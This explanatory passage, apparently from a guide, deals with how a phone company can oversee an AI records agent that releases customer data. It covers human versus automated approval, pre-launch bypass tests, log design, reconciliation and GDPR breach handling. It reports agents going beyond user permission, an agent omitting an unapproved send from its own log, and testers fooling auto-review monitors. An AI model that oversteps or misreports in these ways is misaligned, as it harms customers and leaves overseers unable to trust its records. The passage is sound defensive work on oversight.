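An automated reviewer can read every draft before Reed does. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a detector that warned people when an agent's message might disclose sensitive information. In 2,250 messages, it found 83.8% of the disclosures and raised three false alarms. Even with the warnings, participants correctly recognised leaks 69% of the time when the agent handed control to them at risky moments, and 61% to 63% of the time in the other two set-ups.

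Anthropic's figures suggest that people tend to miss the same errors as an automated check. The check missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers refused six of those 116 (5%), compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the 89% the check alone would have stopped. If a model catches 89% of wrong drafts and Reed independently catches half of the rest, about 0.55 of the ten daily errors would get through. The real number could be higher if Reed tends to miss the same drafts as the model.

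Reed's review is more useful if she has information the model lacks. She can phone the police station, compare the file with the original account record, or notice that a customer seems frightened of someone in her household.

The model should only add checks, as a flag does. Its approval should also stay hidden from Reed until she has decided. If she sees "no problems found" at the top of every screen, she may treat her own review as a formality.

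### Whether a model should replace the approver

The case for replacing Reed is strong if the only aim is to reduce errors. A model that caught 89% of the phone company's wrong drafts would let 1.1 a day through, fewer than any of the three designs, and no customer would wait for a person. It also would not get tired during the day. Adding a human review after the model's could take ten hours a day and catch very little.

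Software companies already use automated review for coding agents. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan. Anthropic announced in October that it would become the default in most Claude apps for many subscribers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI, which stops for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does. In tests with invented cases, the system refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped, for example by transferring data nobody meant to share.

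But these systems are unproven at judging releases of customer data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives earlier results for its check, which missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented data leaks and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user allowed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly counted it as approved by the user.

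Before releasing data, the model has to judge whether "please send my March calls" covers both lines on the account, or whether a court order for "all records" includes message contents. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of Anthropic's check, using tasks where the user's permission was deliberately ambiguous. Yan notes that automated permission systems missed some of the overreach in that test.

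The vendors are cautious too. Trębacz and colleagues write that their system "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and testers misled it into approving commands. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which a company's customers depend on. Sending a woman's new address to her former husband is at least as serious as most such changes, and harder to undo.

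A more accurate model would not settle who is accountable for a wrong release. A model can produce an explanation, but it cannot answer to a court or lose its authority to approve releases. Where the GDPR requires human involvement in a decision, the company also cannot meet that requirement by adding a second model.

This argument is much weaker if Reed approves each draft after five seconds. Her name is in the log, but she can't explain the decision any better than the model could. A company that wants accountability has to pay for the time she needs to form a judgement, and it may be able to afford that only for some releases.

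Turan suggests separating decisions where someone can eventually establish the right answer from those that rest on judgement. For the first kind, such as detecting bank fraud, an organisation can measure the person and the model and use whichever does better. Whether a file belongs to the right Maria Lopez also has a right answer, so the company can test the reviewer and the model on planted drafts. Whether a police order is too broad, or a note about a customer's sister could harm the sister, is a matter of judgement. Those releases should keep a human approver even if a model matches past decisions more often than Reed does.

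If a model outperforms the approvers over several thousand drafts, the company could eventually let it approve releases of billing addresses. A person would then no longer approve every release, and the company should tell its customers and auditors so. It should also name the manager who authorised the change, so that a customer who is harmed can hold someone responsible for it.

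## Testing the controls and keeping the record

The phone company's policy may require approval for every release, but an old key may still let the agent send email without it. So before launch, staff should try to get data out without a valid approval. They should use invented customers, two of them named Maria Lopez, and mailboxes that the company owns.

### Tests before launch

| Test | What staff do | Expected result |
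|---|---|---|
| Agent's keys | Call the release function with the agent's key | The server refuses and logs the attempt |
| Edited payload | Approve a file, then change one digit in it | The approval no longer counts, and the server holds the new file |
| Failed policy service | Switch the service off while approved and unapproved files are waiting | Every file stays on hold, and an alarm goes off |
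| Expired approval | Approve a file, pause the sending program until the approval runs out, then restart it | Nothing leaves |
| Same person | Have an employee instruct the agent and then try to approve its draft | The server refuses her approval |
| Used approval | Submit one approval twice at the same moment | One file leaves |
| Changed facts | Approve a file, then mark the customer's email account as stolen | The server holds the file |
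| Valid release | Have an independent approver approve a correct file | One file leaves, with a complete log entry |

After each test, staff should check the mailbox as well as the error message, because a system can report an error after it has sent the file. They should also repeat the tests for every channel, since a hold on email does not block a download link.

*Approve What, Exactly?*, the paper on approval policies, sets two conditions for an approval to protect anything. Someone who takes over the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that follows. Testing the agent's keys checks part of the first condition, and editing a file after it has been approved checks the second.

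The key test can easily miss keys that the agent can reach, so staff should run it from the computer the agent uses and try every key they find there. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which only the program that carries out an irreversible action holds the key for it. The paper assumes that the company has kept this key away from the agent, but notes that coding assistants typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach.

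Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their checking program on invented workflow plans. It accepted the sound plans and rejected those with a missing approval step, the wrong kind of approval step, or a route around it. The phone company also needs to test both requests the server should allow and requests it should refuse, because a server that refused everything would pass every test in the table that expects a refusal.

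The agent needs tests of its own. In an opinion piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Keivan Navaie, a former adviser to the UK privacy regulator, recommends that companies use invented and unusual cases to check whether an agent collects too much data. For example, staff could email a request for "everything about my line" and see whether the agent tries to open the location history.

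The company should rerun all the tests whenever it changes the agent, the policy or the mail system.

### What each log entry holds

According to Bhatt (2026), in *MCP Server Security*, Maryland's IT department requires logs of MCP tool calls to include at least the time, the action and the outcome. A log with only those fields would show that a file was released at 10:32, but not which customers' calls it contained or who approved the release. Similarly, *Auditable Agents* (2026) says that nobody can reconstruct what happened if a log records a database call without the query or the result.

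Suppose Dana Reed sends back the second draft in case 4510 because it includes the flatmate's calls, and later approves a third. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Case 4510, draft 3 | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Records agent, version 3.2 | To find every draft from a faulty version |
| Person who instructed it | Tom Ellis | To show that he did not approve the draft himself |
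| Approver | Dana Reed, with her security key | To ask her what she checked |
| Policy version | 14 | To judge the release by the rules in force that day |
| Payload fingerprint | 5d07 ... 31af | To show which file she approved |
| Recipient and channel | Email address on the account | To find a redirected file |
| Reason | "Line A only; March complete" | To explain the decision |
| Times | Staged 10:24, approved 10:31, released 10:32 | To find late or expired approvals |

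*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such logs, also records the prompt the approver saw, which protects Reed if the screen misled her. The server should log refusals and expired holds in the same way.

The log should mark every action the agent takes as the agent's. If it lists only Ellis's name, nobody can tell whether he opened 40 accounts or his agent did. A fault in the agent could then look like snooping by an employee, and an employee who did snoop could blame the agent. The enforcement point should write the log entry, including the mark, because an agent that misread a request may also misdescribe what it did.

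### Matching deliveries with approvals

Every day, a program should compare the approvals on the server with the deliveries recorded by the mail gateway, the system that all outgoing email passes through. The agent must not be able to write to either record. Each delivery must match exactly one valid approval, with the same fingerprint, recipient and channel. If the policy requires two approvers, an approval is valid only if both have given it.

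Comparing totals is not enough. With 190 approvals and 190 deliveries, one approved file may have failed to leave while an unapproved one went out. The program has to match them one by one, in both directions:

| What the program finds | Possible cause | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery without an approval | Something went around the hold, or the server lost a record | Treat it as a wrong release until they know more |
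| A delivery with a different fingerprint | Someone changed the file after approval | Compare the two files |
| Two deliveries for one approval | The sending program tried again after a fault | Find out who received the second copy |
| An approval without a delivery | The mail system failed, or the approval expired | Check whether the customer is still waiting |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the only sign of approval is a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, and the approval server has no record of it. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim for the month. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it. The firm should report the lost log as a separate fault.

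The agent's own log cannot replace the gateway's. Zhao proves this by comparing two versions of the same day. In the first, the agent sends two approved files. In the second, it also sends an unapproved file and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, so a check that reads only the log must give the same result for both. If it finds no unapproved releases, it is wrong about the second version.

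Digital signatures protect only entries that exist, so they do not solve this problem. Zhao cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into records that an agent's software kept about itself. Linking the entries cryptographically exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

The daily comparison covers only channels that have a second record. If support replies leave through a chat tool, the company needs a delivery log for that tool too. Even a perfect match does not show that Reed read the files.

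### Who reads the logs

People don't always read what agents record. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the study of software practitioners, combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 people. In the survey, 67% said they checked an agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps. But 42.1% of those who answered the questions about permissions said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of the reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee found the history of an agent's operations hard to verify.

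Among the study's participants, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system that showed where the agent had been. The researchers recommend making important actions, unexpected behaviour and accessed resources easier to find. The participants were volunteers who described their own habits in software work, so the percentages may not hold for a privacy team.

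The phone company should still assume that nobody will read 200 full entries a day. A program can check them all and give the privacy team one page of exceptions, such as "one file delivered twice" or "the agent tried to open location data nine times". The full entries remain available for complaints and audits.

### How much to keep

Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, a company should keep no more personal data than it needs. If the phone company saved a copy of every released file in its log, it would add about 50,000 files a year, and a thief could take customers' call lists from the log without access to the billing system.

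If the company kept only fingerprints, an auditor could confirm that a given file was the one Reed approved, but could not see what Reed had approved without a copy of the file. The company could instead keep the files for 90 days, long enough to audit a sample and answer most complaints, and keep the fingerprints and decisions for longer. A customer who complained after a year would get a less complete answer.

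A fingerprint can reveal a short reply. Someone who has the fingerprint of "your next bill goes to 14 Mill Lane" could compute the fingerprint of that sentence with every address in town until one matched. The server should therefore mix a secret key into each fingerprint.

The company can also limit what each reader sees. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes showing an auditor the policy versions and credential limits, and a customer only the actions that involve her. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed for the comparison. The mail gateway could store the file's fingerprint, the recipient and the time without keeping a copy of the file.

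### How to read the running measures

Five measures can show whether the system is still working:

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate: refused drafts as a share of all decisions | It falls by half | The agent's drafts have improved |
| Time per decision | Close reviews drop from ten minutes to four | A new screen makes the sources easier to check |
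| Expired holds | More payloads run out of time | Customers withdrew their requests |
| Late replies | Replies miss the legal deadline | The company lawfully extended some deadlines |
| Wrong releases found in audit | The share rises | The auditors have become better at finding errors |

The measures are more useful together. If late replies rise while decisions get faster, the company probably has too few approvers and they are rushing.

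The refusal rate is the easiest to misread. Leaving aside good drafts that approvers refuse by mistake, it equals the share of drafts that are wrong multiplied by the approvers' catch rate. Suppose the phone company's approvers refuse six of 200 drafts a day in January and three a day in June:

| | Wrong drafts a day | Catch rate | Refusals a day | Wrong releases a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
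| June, if the drafts are better | 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| June, if the review is weaker | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

The refusal rate can fall from 3% to 1.5% because the agent makes fewer errors or because approvers miss more of them. Wrong releases halve in the first case but nearly double in the second. Planted drafts can show which has happened. If approvers still catch about 60 of 100 planted drafts, the agent has probably improved, but if they catch about 30, the review has become weaker. The company should leave planted drafts out of the refusal rate.

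### What a clean audit proves

Planted drafts test the approvers, while an audit looks for wrong releases that got past them. Suppose auditors recheck 300 randomly chosen releases and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

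The company can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this limit. At 200 releases a day, a 1% error rate still allows up to two wrong releases a day, or 500 in a year of 250 working days.

| Errors found in 300 releases | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong releases a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2 |
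| 1 | 1.6% | About 3 |
| 2 | 2.1% | About 4 |

To be equally confident that it makes no more than one wrong release a week, the company would have to show that its error rate is below 0.1%. That would take about 3,000 checks that find no errors. At 15 minutes each, they would take 750 hours, compared with 75 hours for 300 checks.

The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 80%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. The sample must also be random, so auditors should not skip long files or let approvers choose the files. Rare kinds of release need their own audit. If the company sends police five phone locations a day, a sample of 300 will include only about seven or eight, so it makes more sense to recheck all five every day.

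### After a wrong release

Suppose a customer named Maria Lopez reports that she has received another Maria Lopez's call records and home address. The company should first cancel the agent's keys and pause the program that sends approved payloads. The pause is needed because other files with the same fault may already be approved. Employees can handle urgent police orders by hand in the meantime.

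Nobody should delete or tidy anything. Bhatt tells Maryland's state employees to disconnect the agent's tools, preserve logs and settings, and contact the security team within an hour instead of investigating themselves.

Next, the company should switch off any download link, check whether anyone has opened it, and ask the recipient to confirm in writing that she has deleted the file. If the release could put someone in danger, the company should phone to warn that person before doing anything else.

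Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR govern who else must know:

- **The regulator.** The company must report the breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, according to GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. A later report must explain the delay.
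- **The people affected.** The company must tell them if the breach is likely to cause a high risk to their rights and freedoms. In this case that means the woman whose records went out, who may not know that anything has happened.

If the company discovers a breach at 4 p.m. on Friday, it should plan to report it by 4 p.m. on Monday. If it does not tell the people affected, the regulator can order it to, according to the text in Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification*. The company must also document a breach it decides not to report, according to Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, and the regulator can ask to see that record.

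The reporting rules may loosen. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require reports to the regulator only for breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). As of November 24, talks could not begin until the European Parliament had adopted its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), so the 72-hour deadline still applied.

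Finally, the company has to correct the rule that let the file through. If the server accepted a matching name as proof of the right account, the new rule could require a second detail, such as the customer's login. Staff should search the log for other releases under the old rule, since this Maria Lopez may be only the first customer to complain. Then, before giving the agent new keys, they should recreate the case with invented data, check that the server now refuses the file, and add the case to the pre-launch tests.
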